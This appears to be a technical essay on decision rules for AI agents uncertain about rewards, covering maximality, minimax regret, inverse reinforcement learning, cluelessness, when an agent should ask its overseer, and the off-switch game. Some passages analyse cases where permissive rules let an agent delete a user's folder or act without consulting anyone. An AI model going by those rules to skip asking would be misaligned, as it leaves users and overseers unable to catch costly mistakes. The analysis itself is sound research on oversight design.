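Those 72 policies came from a version of Regan and Boutilier's algorithm that first explores around the policies that have improved the approximation most. Oh and Kim's own approximate method had no such priority order and needed about 730 policies for the same accuracy, though it finished in 26 seconds instead of four minutes. So 72 is closer to what a well-chosen sample needs, and a poorly chosen one may need ten times as many.

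Even when the error in minimax regret is small, the omitted policies could be much better than the sampled ones under some reward function that doesn't determine the worst case. A later paper, Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, measures the largest gap between the best policy overall and the best one in the sample across all feasible reward functions. In random problems with 128 states, 500 policies reduced this gap to less than 1% of its starting value, and 2,000 reduced it to nearly 0.1%.

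The same paper reports a less encouraging result for a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as hand-washing. The system's reward function has dimension 12. The researchers kept fewer than 5% of the policies that could be best, so that each calculation took no more than a second. With that sample fixed, the guaranteed bound on regret stalled at roughly 18% of its starting level, however much the system learned about the reward. The bound reached zero only when they replaced policies in the sample as the set of feasible rewards narrowed. A small sample can represent the whole set of policies well at first but omit the one that later turns out to be best.

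The geometry of these problems helps to explain why near-equivalents are common. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, study planning problems with several costs, each averaged over the long run. If the agent may randomise, the achievable combinations of costs form a solid with flat faces, and the undominated combinations lie on part of its surface. Each corner on that part corresponds to a deterministic policy that is best under some positive weighting of the costs. Every such policy has at least one undominated neighbour, which differs from it in exactly one state.

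Neighbouring policies can lead to very different outcomes even though they differ in only one state. In a 64-state problem they agree in 63 states, and the agent may seldom visit the last one, but the difference matters a lot if that is the state in which the robot decides whether to delete someone's files. Luo and Pappas's theorem counts differing states and puts no limit on how much the outcomes can differ. The value gaps in Regan and Boutilier's experiments are small when measured by the reward hypotheses themselves, so they don't rule out a harm that none of the hypotheses measures.

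### Worst cases and perturbed cases

A low reward dimension doesn't guarantee a small set under maximality. Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020), in *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision*, give a counterexample with two objectives, which can stand for two reward hypotheses. At each step, the agent chooses which hypothesis gets a point. After 20 steps, the two totals always add up to 20, so no policy dominates another and maximality permits all 1,048,576. But these policies produce only 21 different pairs of totals, so most are exactly equivalent to others in the set.

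If the stakes double at each step, every policy gives a different pair of totals. Each pair still has the same sum, so all the policies remain undominated, and there are over a million distinct outcomes with just two hypotheses. The mixture rule doesn't exclude any policies, because they all tie for best when the two hypotheses have equal weight.

This example depends on exact numbers. The smallest stake is about two millionths of the largest, so a 1% error in the large stakes would far exceed it. Smoothed analysis is a formal way to study this kind of dependence. An adversary sets up the problem, random noise changes the numbers slightly, and the analyst calculates how bad the result is on average. Spielman and Teng introduced the method to explain why some algorithms run faster than their worst case suggests.

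Moitra and O'Donnell (2010), in *Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts*, apply this to plans made of $N$ yes-or-no choices. The adversary may restrict which plans are available and may fix one of the $m$ objectives completely. The other $m-1$ are sums over the choices, with values that are partly random. A parameter $\phi$ limits how precisely the adversary can set those values: a value spread evenly over an interval of width 1 has $\phi=1$, and narrower intervals have larger $\phi$. They prove that the expected number of undominated plans is at most

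$$2\,\bigl(4\phi(m-1)\bigr)^{m(m-1)/2}\,N^{2(m-1)}.$$

For two objectives, the bound is $8\phi N^2$. With $\phi=1$ and $N=100$ choices, on average at most 80,000 of about $10^{30}$ plans are undominated. With three objectives the bound rises to about $10^{11}$, which is still a tiny share of the plans but far too many for anyone to review. For 20 choices and three objectives, the bound exceeds the total number of plans, so it gives no information (own calculation).

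For four objectives, Moitra and O'Donnell reduced the bound's growth from $N^{97}$ to $N^6$. Brunsch and Röglin (2010) showed in *Lower Bounds for the Smoothed Number of Pareto optimal Solutions* that the exponent must keep growing with the number of objectives. Random noise therefore removes the exponential dependence on the length of the plan, but every extra objective can still multiply the count by a power of $N$.

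Whether the noise is realistic depends on where the reward hypotheses come from. Rewards estimated from data contain error of roughly the right kind. Rewards that a person writes down may not, and they often contain exact zeros because many choices have nothing to do with a given objective. In Moitra and O'Donnell's model, noise would turn those zeros into small non-zero values. Brunsch and Röglin (2011), in *Improved Smoothed Analysis of Multiobjective Optimization*, prove a bound that allows exact zeros, but it is much weaker, with the exponent of $N$ rising from 4 to 14 for three objectives.

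In practice, the number of undominated solutions seems to grow more slowly than these bounds suggest. Röglin (2020) writes in *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* that in applications it grows only moderately with the size of most problems.

### Rounding

Another way to limit the count is to ignore differences too small to matter. In the example with one point per step, 20 steps produce only 21 outcomes because the totals are whole numbers. Mandow and colleagues generalise this. Suppose that an episode lasts at most $T$ steps, that rewards are whole numbers within a range of width $R$, and that neither chance nor discounting plays any part. With $m$ hypotheses, the number of undominated outcomes is at most

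$$(RT+1)^{m-1}.$$

Once the first $m-1$ totals are fixed, only the outcome with the highest last total can be undominated. If any of the assumptions fails, the number of undominated outcomes can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, and in some problems with loops it is infinite.

Rounding every value to a multiple of $\varepsilon$ restores a bound on the number of outcomes the planner keeps. After $T$ steps, it keeps at most $\lceil (RT+1)/\varepsilon\rceil^{m-1}$, even when chance affects what happens.

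Mandow and colleagues tested this on a grid in which a submarine has two objectives, to find a valuable treasure and to make few moves. Where it has a choice of direction, it goes the wrong way in a fifth of its moves. On a grid six columns wide, the submarine has 34,243 undominated outcomes. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 reduces that to 238, and rounding to the nearest 0.1 reduces it to 36. The area of outcomes that the set dominates, a common measure of its quality, is 252.6 without rounding and 253.0 with the coarsest rounding. This small increase is an error, because rounding can push values above what the submarine can achieve. On a grid seven columns wide, the exact method didn't finish within 96 hours.

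Recent research has put more effort into covering the permissible set than into counting it. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) trains one policy that takes the weights as an input and stands in for the whole set. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, instead look for a short list of language models such that, for any weighting of $d$ rewards such as helpfulness and conciseness, at least one model on the list is nearly the best available. Their algorithm lays a grid over the possible weights, trains a model only where the existing ones might not be good enough, and then discards redundant models. They prove that the list never needs more than

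$$d\left(2+\frac6\mu\ln\frac1\alpha\right)^{d-1}$$

models, where smaller values of $\mu$ and $\alpha$ demand a closer approximation.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of policies or reward hypotheses, but it is loose. With $\mu=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, it allows 557 models for two rewards and about 232,000 for three (own calculation). The guarantee at those settings is also modest. If the objective includes no penalty for departing from the original model, the chosen model may fall short of the best by 20%, plus 6% or 9% of the largest total reward any model can achieve.

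The reward dimension is in the exponent, as it is in the count of regions. Unlike maximality, both rounding and short lists also require someone to decide how large a difference in reward to ignore, which is hard when the rewards have no natural unit.

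## When every action becomes permissible

Maximality permits all $n$ actions once there are about $2\log_2 n$ independent reward hypotheses. Two hypotheses are enough if one is the opposite of the other. Suppose the agent's hypotheses include both a reward function $u$ and its opposite, $-u$. If action $b$ beats action $a$ under $u$, then $a$ beats $b$ under $-u$. No action beats another under both, so maximality permits every action, however many there are.

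Adding hypotheses never shrinks the permissible set, so if two hypotheses together make every action permissible, the agent has to drop or change one of them before it can exclude any action.

### Conditions for each rule

The mixture rule also permits every action in this case, but for a different reason. At equal weights, $u$ and $-u$ cancel, so every action scores zero and ties for best. The list rule doesn't use this average and permits only the best action under $u$ and the best under $-u$, which is the worst under $u$.

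The table gives the general conditions. The last column assumes that no hypothesis gives two actions the same score.

| Rule | Excludes nothing exactly when | Permitted by $u$ and $-u$ | Fewest hypotheses that permit all $n$ actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| List rule | every action is best under some hypothesis | the best and worst actions under $u$ | $n$ |
| Mixture rule | no lottery over the actions beats any action on every hypothesis | everything | 2 |
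| Maximality | no single action beats another on every hypothesis | everything | 2 |

Without ties, the list rule needs $n$ hypotheses to permit all $n$ actions, because each hypothesis has only one best action. The mixture rule can permit them all with two hypotheses, even if no mixture ties all the actions. For example, number the actions $0,1,2,\dots$ and let action $k$ score $k$ under one hypothesis and $-k^2$ under the other. With weight $w$ on the first, the average $wk-(1-w)k^2$ peaks at $k=w/(2(1-w))$, which can take any nonnegative value, so every action is the unique best for some range of weights.

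With two hypotheses and no ties, maximality permits every action exactly when one ranking reverses the other. With three hypotheses, it can permit every action even if no two rankings are opposites. For example, if the rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each pair of actions appears in both orders, so maximality permits all three.

Ties make it easier for every action to become permissible. Maximality, as defined in the table, permits an action if, for each rival, it ties with that rival under at least one hypothesis. Walley's stricter version permits every action exactly when, for each pair, either each action ranks above the other under some hypothesis or the two tie under every hypothesis.

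The mixture rule and maximality can disagree when hypotheses are only roughly opposed. Suppose three actions score 0, 1 and 2 under one hypothesis and 2, 0.9 and 0 under the other. At equal weights, the middle action averages 0.95 and the other two average 1. At any other weights, one of those two beats it by more. The mixture rule therefore excludes the middle action, but would permit it if its second score were 1.1. Maximality permits it in both cases because the two hypotheses rank the actions in opposite orders.

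Opposed pairs are the simplest case of hypotheses that cancel, but three hypotheses can cancel even when no two are opposites. For example, the weights $(2,-1)$, $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-1)$ on two reward features add up to zero. If we subtract action $a$'s reward from action $b$'s under each hypothesis, the three differences therefore also add up to zero, so $b$ can't beat $a$ under all three. As a result, maximality and the mixture rule permit every action on any menu.

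A theorem that Paul Gordan proved in 1873 gives the converse for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If no mixture of the hypotheses cancels, some change in the features is an improvement under all of them. Maximality then excludes the worse of any two actions on the menu that differ by such a change. Agreement about one feature can be enough. If every hypothesis gives damage a negative weight, every mixture does too, so none cancels, and the agent can reject the more damaging of two plans that differ only in the damage they do.

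### Whether behaviour can rule out the opposite reward

An agent that learns from watching someone can drop $-u$ only if it assumes something about how well that person pursues her goals. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that she pursues them perfectly, and they characterise all the reward functions for which her policy is optimal. In every state, her action must be worth at least as much as any alternative, given that she follows her policy afterwards. Write $Q_R(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following her policy $\pi$, when the reward function is $R$. The condition is

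$$Q_R(s,\pi(s))-Q_R(s,a)\ge 0\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a.$$

Changing the sign of $R$ changes the sign of every difference, so $R$ and $-R$ can both meet the condition only if all the differences are zero, meaning that her choices don't matter under $R$. If the agent is right that she acts optimally, her behaviour therefore rules out at least one of $R$ and $-R$ whenever her choices matter under $R$.

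A constant reward function passes this test because it fits any behaviour, and it is enough to make every action permissible under all three rules. All actions tie for best under it, which satisfies the list rule and the mixture rule, and no action beats another, which satisfies maximality. Only Walley's version is unaffected, because it also compares the actions under the remaining hypotheses.

Early methods avoided the problem by choosing the single reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Teaching slides from Brown University (2024) also cap the rewards, which would otherwise be unbounded. Requiring a wide margin keeps these methods from choosing the constant function, but that preference comes from the designer rather than from the observed behaviour.

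People deviate from optimal behavior in systematic ways. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of her biases. Even an observer who knows her policy perfectly still has to split it into these two parts. Any reward function is consistent with her policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

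The opposed pair comes back through planners that aim at the reverse of the reward they are given. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R),$$

so the two descriptions predict the same behaviour. Someone who plays strong chess moves may be a good player who wants to win. She may also want to lose and always pick the moves that serve this goal worst. Watching more games does not help, and nor does watching her in other environments, because the two descriptions never disagree about what she will do.

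An agent that cannot tell $R$ from $-R$ risks a large loss whatever it does. Its regret under $R$ and its regret under $-R$ always add up to the gap between the best and worst values that any policy can achieve under $R$, so at least one of them is half of that gap or more. Taking $R$ to be the reward function with the widest gap shows that, for any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this general bound from Everitt and others.

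Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest description favours degenerate ones, such as a reward of zero everywhere paired with a planner that ignores rewards. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. A sensible description is longer because it has to specify many biases and their sizes, including how far an irrelevant number shifts the price that people will pay for chocolate or wine. Turning $(p,R)$ into $(-p,-R)$ takes only a few extra symbols, so the two are almost equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that no amount of observation can supply them. People routinely agree about what others want, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

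The best reply is that the degenerate descriptions may not be simpler than the real one. They are short only if the person's policy can be described briefly, and the shortest description of it might be her real planner applied to her real reward. Every degenerate description would then contain the real one plus something extra, so a search that tried short programs first would find the real one first. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the real description is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. However, the real description also determines which of her habits are mistakes, and nobody has found a simple way to infer that from her behaviour, so the dispute looks unresolved.

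If the reply is right, it also helps against $-R$, because $-R$ has a slightly longer description than the real reward, $R$. Suppose each extra bit of length halves a description's prior probability and the negation adds ten bits. Then $R$ is 1,024 times as probable as $-R$, and a Bayesian choosing between the two would act on $R$. But program length depends on the programming language, and in some languages $-R$ would have the shorter description. An agent that keeps every hypothesis of roughly equal simplicity, without weighting them, would still keep both $R$ and $-R$. A single sincere statement that she prefers one outcome to another could remove one of them, but treating the statement as sincere is already a normative assumption.

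### Two charities and the distant future

Hypotheses can also be opposed when there is no doubt about values, because two theories of an action's consequences can disagree about whether it does good or harm. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) develops this case for charitable giving. It compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which gives seriously ill children a special experience at an average cost of about \$7,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that spending between \$757 and \$3,197 on nets does as much good as preventing a young child's death. The money for one wish could therefore do as much good as preventing two to ten deaths.

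Mogensen argues that these effects are a tiny part of the total. Saving children may increase the population, or reduce it because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them, and the studies conflict. A larger population may produce more inventions or put more strain on the environment, and either could slightly change the risk of human extinction. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, a change in the risk of one in $10^{15}$ is worth ten lives, which is enough to cancel the nets' advantage (own calculation).

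Mogensen represents the donor's beliefs by a set of probability distributions, following a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Greaves. If the wish has a higher expected value than the nets under at least one of these distributions, maximality permits both donations. He thinks that a reasonable donor's set includes such a distribution, but admits that he cannot prove this and relies largely on intuition.

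Suppose the nets save $c$ more lives than the wish in the short run. In the long run, compared with the wish, they do $L$ lives' worth of good under one hypothesis and $L$ lives' worth of harm under another. Their total lead is $c+L$ under the first hypothesis and $c-L$ under the second. If $L$ is smaller than $c$, the nets are better under both. If $L$ is larger, the wish is better under the second, so neither option ranks above the other, however good the evidence about $c$ is.

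When there are more options, requiring an action to be best under some hypothesis may restore part of the ranking. Someone who thinks that nets do harm by increasing the population should presumably fund family planning instead of a wish. Suppose nets score 10 if population growth is good and $-8$ if it is bad, family planning scores $-8$ and 10, and the wish scores 0 either way. Maximality permits the wish, but the list rule excludes it. The mixture rule also excludes it, because either nets or family planning averages at least 1 at any weights.

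If each $-8$ becomes $-12$, both programmes average $-1$ at equal weights, and the mixture rule permits the wish again. Mogensen discusses only the version without averages. He is unsure whether a suitable alternative exists, because many programmes that looked sensible have had no effect or done harm.

### The objection that maximality permits too much

Critics of maximality see such cases as a reason to reject it, because a decision rule is supposed to help people decide. Almost any action might have large long-run effects, and we don't know whether they would be good or bad, so a person who takes that uncertainty seriously will find almost everything permissible under maximality. Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule maximality out, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are true.

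The uncertainty may be even deeper than Mogensen suggests. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that he leaves out matters people know even less about, such as what alien civilisations would do if humanity did not, and important considerations nobody has thought of yet.

One reply is to put limits on the weights of the hypotheses. Someone who cannot justify giving a hypothesis a weight of exactly 50% may still be sure that the weight lies between 30% and 70%. They can then exclude an action if another has a higher average reward throughout that range. Because the averages change linearly with the weight, they only need to check the two ends of the range.

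This works well on the earlier five-action example, where maximality without limits on the weights permits A, B, C and D. If the weight on the first hypothesis is limited to between 30% and 70%, C averages between 3.5 and 5.5. D always scores 6, so it beats C, and only A, B and D remain permissible. If the weight is limited to between 45% and 55%, D beats every other action.

The limits on the weight mean little, though, unless both hypotheses measure reward in the same unit. If the agent multiplies every score under the second hypothesis by 100 and keeps the weight between 45% and 55%, B rather than D beats every other action, so the designer's choice of scale could determine which action wins.

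If two hypotheses are exact opposites, $u$ and $-u$, an agent needs only to be sure that $-u$ deserves less than half the weight to recover the full ranking of actions under $u$. When $-u$ has weight $w$, the average is $(1-2w)u$, which ranks the actions exactly as $u$ does whenever $w$ is below one half.

The choice between the charities is harder. Let $c$ be 5 lives and $L$ be 1,000, and let $w$ be the weight on the hypothesis that the nets do long-run harm. The nets' average lead is $1005-2000w$, which is positive when $w$ is below 50.25%. A donor whose range for $w$ is 30% to 45% should choose the nets. A range of 40% to 60% gives no ranking, and neither does 49% to 51%, because both include 50.25%. With a larger $L$, this threshold moves closer to one half. So limits on weights restore a ranking when the evidence favours one side, but in Mogensen's case the donor has no idea which side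 it favours.

Defenders of maximality answer that such a donor should perhaps expect no ranking. *Should you go with your best guess* suggests that people may have no reason to consider most interventions good, bad or exactly neutral for the far future in expectation. The objection assumes that there must be some guidance in the evidence. If there is none, any guidance a rule gave would be unfounded.

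The charity example supports this up to a point. The nets lead by 1,005 lives under one hypothesis and trail by 995 under the other. If the wish also saved one life, the figures would be 1,004 and 996, and maximality would still permit both donations. That seems right, since one extra life could decide between two options of equal value but doesn't help determine which of two huge effects is real. However, maximality also permits both options if 99 hypotheses put the nets ahead by 1,000 lives and one puts them behind by a single life. The permissible set therefore doesn't show whether the options are unranked because the evidence is in deep conflict or because of one stray hypothesis.

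Lack of guidance can also lead an agent to miss a guaranteed gain. In an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, an agent is offered two bets on the same event, one after the other. The first loses \$10 if the event happens and pays \$15 if it doesn't. The second pays \$15 if it happens and loses \$10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees \$5. If the event's probability may be anything from 20% to 80%, each bet has an expected value between $-\$5$ and \$10, so maximality permits declining each of them, and an agent that treats the offers separately may end up with nothing.

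Elga concluded that rational agents need precise probabilities. Chandler, in *Subjective probabilities need not be sharp*, objects that an agent who knows about both offers should consider the later choice when valuing the first bet. He proves that at least one rule for imprecise probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's requirement, though the most permissive rules still violate it. An agent that compares whole policies also avoids the loss if it sticks to the policy it picks. Accepting both bets yields \$5 whatever the probability and declining both yields nothing, so maximality excludes the second policy.

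Another reply to the complaint is that precise weights give guidance but may be arbitrary. Chandler illustrates this with a standard puzzle about complete ignorance. Someone who knows only the range of a quantity $X$ seems to know just as little about $1/X$, but if she spreads her probability evenly over the values of $X$, it is uneven over the values of $1/X$.

This can change what an agent does. Suppose a delivery robot can take a detour that costs three minutes and prevents one breakage. Its designers know only that preventing a breakage is worth between one and nine minutes. If they spread their probability evenly over that range, the expected benefit is five minutes, and the robot takes the detour. They could equally well have asked how many breakages a minute is worth, which is between one ninth and one, and spread their probability evenly over that. The expected benefit of the detour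 is then

$$\tfrac98\ln 9\approx 2.5\text{ minutes},$$

and the robot goes straight on (own calculation). Nothing the designers know favours one way of asking over the other. Maximality permits both routes.

One response is to estimate the total value anyway and choose the option that is best in expectation. Greaves called this the "sceptical response", and Lewis (2023) notes in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that she allowed it may be correct in the end. When an agent has to choose a route, a designer may prefer that it use an arbitrary number that anyone can inspect rather than choose arbitrarily among permissible actions.

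The ends of the range are also arbitrary. If the robot's designers had put the lower end at 3.1 minutes instead of one, the detour would be better throughout the range and maximality would require it. Maximality would forbid the detour if they had put the upper end at 2.9. But moving the upper end anywhere between three and nine minutes doesn't change which actions are permissible, so the designers need to defend only the claim that the range extends to both sides of three.

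## When a permissive agent asks, and whether it has to

Under maximality, the delivery robot may either take the detour or go straight on. Its designers can let it pick arbitrarily or have it ask a person, in which case they also have to decide when it should ask.

### Three triggers

The simplest rule is for the agent to ask whenever more than one action is permissible. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a robot planner that works this way, though its set of actions comes from confidence scores rather than from comparing rewards. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence score. The system keeps every option that scores above a threshold.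 It sets the threshold from 400 solved examples, so that the right option is among those kept with a probability the user chooses. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks. The planner needed 10 to 24% less help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with. Its guarantee of success assumes that the person always answers correctly.

With a stakes trigger, the agent asks only if two permissible actions differ by more than a set amount under some hypothesis. With a value trigger, it asks only if the expected gain from an answer outweighs the burden of asking. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why uncertainty alone is a poor guide to that gain. An agent can be very unsure how much reward it will get even when the same action is best under every plausible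 model, in which case no answer could improve its choice.

In both of the following cases, interrupting someone subtracts 1 point. In the first, a robot has 50 permissible routes, and each scores between 9.9 and 10 under every hypothesis. In the second, an agent that needs to free disk space can delete a folder or archive it. Archiving scores 5 whether or not the user still needs the folder. Deleting scores 10 if she doesn't and −90 if she does.

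| Trigger | 50 similar routes | Delete or archive |
|---|---|---|
| Set size: more than one permissible action | asks | asks |
| Stakes: a difference of more than 2 under some hypothesis | goes ahead | asks |
| Value: expected gain from an answer above 1 | goes ahead | asks if the chance that she needs the folder is between about 1% and 80% |

An answer about the routes can gain the agent at most 0.1. The gain from an answer about the folder depends on the probability $w$ that the user still needs it. If the agent would archive the folder without an answer, it loses 5 points when she doesn't need it, so asking gains $5(1-w)$ on average. If it would delete the folder, it loses 95 points when she does need it, so asking gains $95w$ on average. An agent that would make the better choice without asking gains the smaller of these two amounts. At even odds that is 2.5, which is enough to justify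 asking. At $w=0.9$ it is only 0.5, so the agent archives the folder without asking, although the stakes trigger would still make it ask.

A permissive agent may have no single $w$. It can still calculate the largest gain over all values of $w$, which is 4.75 here, and ask the overseer if that gain exceeds the cost of asking. The largest gain equals the minimax regret of an agent that may randomise, so the agent can calculate it without choosing weights (own calculation).

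The value trigger also assumes that an agent that doesn't ask will choose sensibly. Suppose the agent could compress the folder instead, for 9.5 points if the user doesn't need it and 4.5 if she does. Compressing is never more than half a point below the best action, so the user's answer can't be worth the 1 point needed to set off the value trigger. But deleting is still permissible, and an agent that picks arbitrarily might do it. The stakes trigger would make the agent ask in this case. The value and stakes triggers both need scores in a common unit, but the set-size trigger does not.

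### How the ask rate grows

If no hypothesis gives two actions the same score, the set-size trigger fires on the same decisions under the list rule, the mixture rule and maximality. All three rules permit only one action if every hypothesis ranks it first, and if two hypotheses rank different actions first, all three permit both. The choice of rule therefore affects only how many options the agent lists when it asks.

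Suppose the agent's preferred action is the best one under its main hypothesis, and it keeps $m$ others as well. If each of these independently ranks a different action first on a share $q$ of decisions, all of them agree with the preferred action with probability $(1-q)^m$. The ask rate is therefore

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

With $q$ at 2%, the ask rate is 18% for 10 hypotheses, 64% for 50 and 98% for 200. It passes 50% at 35 hypotheses. To keep the rate at 5% with 200 hypotheses, each one could disagree on only about one decision in 3,900 (own calculation).

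A disagreement rate of 2% is already very low. If the scores of 100 actions were independent across hypotheses, two hypotheses would rank the same action highest only 1% of the time, and the agent would consult its overseer on 99% of its decisions.

Correlation lowers the ask rate because one question covers all the hypotheses that disagree on the same decision. If every hypothesis disagrees on the same 2% of decisions, the ask rate stays at 2% however many hypotheses there are. In a more realistic, intermediate case, nine tenths of decisions are routine and every hypothesis agrees on them. On the remaining tenth, each hypothesis independently disagrees 20% of the time, so each still disagrees on 2% of decisions overall.

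| Hypotheses $m$ | Independent disagreement | Disagreement on a tenth of decisions | Disagreement on the same 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 8.9% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 10% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 10% | 2% |

In the intermediate case, the ask rate can't exceed 10%. The rate can be higher than it is when hypotheses are independent. If no two hypotheses ever disagreed with the preferred action on the same decision, 50 of them would be enough to make the agent ask every time. These figures apply to an agent that has not yet learned anything from the answers.

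Designers could make the agent ask less by requiring less than full agreement. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes a test of this kind for language-model agents. The agent attempts the same task several times, and its answer counts as reliable if a large enough share of the attempts agree. Applied to ten independent reward hypotheses with a threshold of 90%, the test would cut the ask rate from 18% to 1.6%. With 200 hypotheses the agent would almost never ask, because it would ask only if more than 20 disagreed, and on average only four do (own calculation). This reverses the growth in the ask rate, but one hypothesis under which deleting the folder is a disaster can no longer stop the agent if the other 199 favour deletion.

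### Asking as one of the actions

An agent that can ask has one more action to compare with the rest. If the person answers correctly, asking scores as much as the best action under the true hypothesis, minus a penalty for the question. In the folder example, with a penalty of 1, asking scores 9 if the user doesn't need the folder and 4 if she does.

Under the first hypothesis, deleting is best (10), asking is second (9) and archiving is last. Under the second, the order is reversed, with archiving at 5 and asking at 4. No action beats another under both hypotheses, so maximality permits all three, and the agent may delete the folder without asking. The mixture rule also permits all three.

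This holds for any question that carries a penalty. An action that is best under some hypothesis beats asking under that hypothesis, because asking leads at best to the same action and adds the penalty. Asking therefore can't exclude that action under any of the three rules. The list rule is the least favourable to asking, because it never permits a question that carries a penalty. It evaluates every action as if one hypothesis were certain to be true, and an agent that is certain gains nothing from an answer.

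If asking carries no penalty, it does as well as deleting under one hypothesis and better under the other. The same is true of asking compared with archiving. Walley's stricter version of maximality then rules out both deleting and archiving, so the agent must ask. If asking reduces the reward even slightly, the agent no longer has to ask.

Being able to ask can even make a permissive agent less cautious when it doesn't ask. In the earlier five-action example, A scores 10 and 0, B scores 0 and 10, and D scores 6 under both hypotheses. With a penalty of 1, asking scores 9 under both, which is better than D either way and so rules D out. The agent may now ask, or take A or B without asking, but it may no longer take D, the safest action for an agent that doesn't ask.

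If designers want an agent to ask whenever several actions are permissible, they have to add that as a separate principle. The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a reason to doubt that the principle holds in general. In *Human in the Loop!*, she holds that when options are uncertain or incomparable, nothing about the options themselves rules out flipping a coin. She makes an exception for hard choices, such as between two careers, where the options are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equally good. In those cases, she thinks a coin toss is unacceptable and the machine should bring in a human. Her argument for allowing coin flips is persuasive when nobody knows more than the agent does, but much less so for the folder, because the user probably knows whether she needs it.

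### Paying to avoid free evidence

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for an agent with precise probabilities. Such an agent therefore has no reason to refuse a free answer. If it learns the answer before acting, it can pick the best action for each thing it might learn, so on average it does at least as well as if it had to pick a single action for all of them.

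This guarantee weakens when an agent has a set of probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, give an example with two urns of ten marbles each. In total, ten marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn a marble is drawn from. The agent may bet on black, winning 3 if right and losing 1 if wrong.

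Before the agent knows which urn the coin toss selected, the chance of black is exactly one half, and the bet is worth 1. Once it knows, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because that urn might hold only white marbles or only black ones. The bet is then worth anything from −1 to 3, and the agent may take it or refuse it. When evidence makes a precise probability imprecise, as it does here, the effect is called dilation.

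Now suppose that staying ignorant costs a small amount $\delta$. An agent that pays this will bet, with an expected value of $1-\delta$. An agent that learns doesn't know what it will do afterwards, since both choices will be permissible. Suppose the first urn holds all the black marbles. The expected value of learning is then 1.5 if the agent bets only on that urn, 1 if it always bets, 0 if it never bets and −0.5 if it bets only on the other urn. Since $1-\delta$ lies inside this range, neither option beats the other, and maximality permits the agent to pay to avoid free evidence.

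An agent that maximises its worst expected payoff does worse. It refuses the bet whichever urn it learns, so learning is worth nothing to it, and it must pay any price below 1 to stay ignorant.

Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always permits an agent to learn free evidence, even if it also permits the agent to pay to avoid it. The proof takes any single probability distribution in the agent's set. Whatever the agent learns, the action that is best under that distribution will be permissible, so one possible result of learning is that the agent always chooses that action. By Good's theorem, this result is at least as good under that distribution as not learning. Not learning therefore can't beat every possible result of learning. They note that Levi's E-admissibility also always permits learning free evidence, and argue that no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs could altogether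 forbid paying to avoid it.

The result is about uncertain facts and assumes that the agent's utility function is precise. It also applies to reward hypotheses if the agent treats which hypothesis is true as the uncertain fact. But it guarantees only that the agent may gather evidence, not that it must, and only when doing so uses no time or other resources. Asking an overseer usually uses time they could spend on something else.

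Dilation happens only when the meaning of the evidence depends on something the agent knows nothing about. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) discusses an example in which someone paints over a fair coin and writes a statement on the heads side if it is true and on the tails side if it is false. An agent that has no idea whether the statement is true learns nothing useful from seeing which side lands up. A terse "fine" from an overseer could be similar evidence if the agent doesn't know which of two plans she was reading. Molinari replies that such agents do value evidence in a weaker sense, because they still treat their better-informed selves as experts. That may answer the charge that they are irrational, but it doesn't mean they will ask the overseer.

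### The off-switch game

An agent with a single probability distribution can have a reason to ask. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that wants to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know what that utility is. It is considering an action whose value to her, $U$, may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

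| Robot's choice | She would switch it off | She would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

If she lets the robot go ahead exactly when $U$ is at least zero, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative. Neth illustrates this with Stuart Russell's example of an assistant that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

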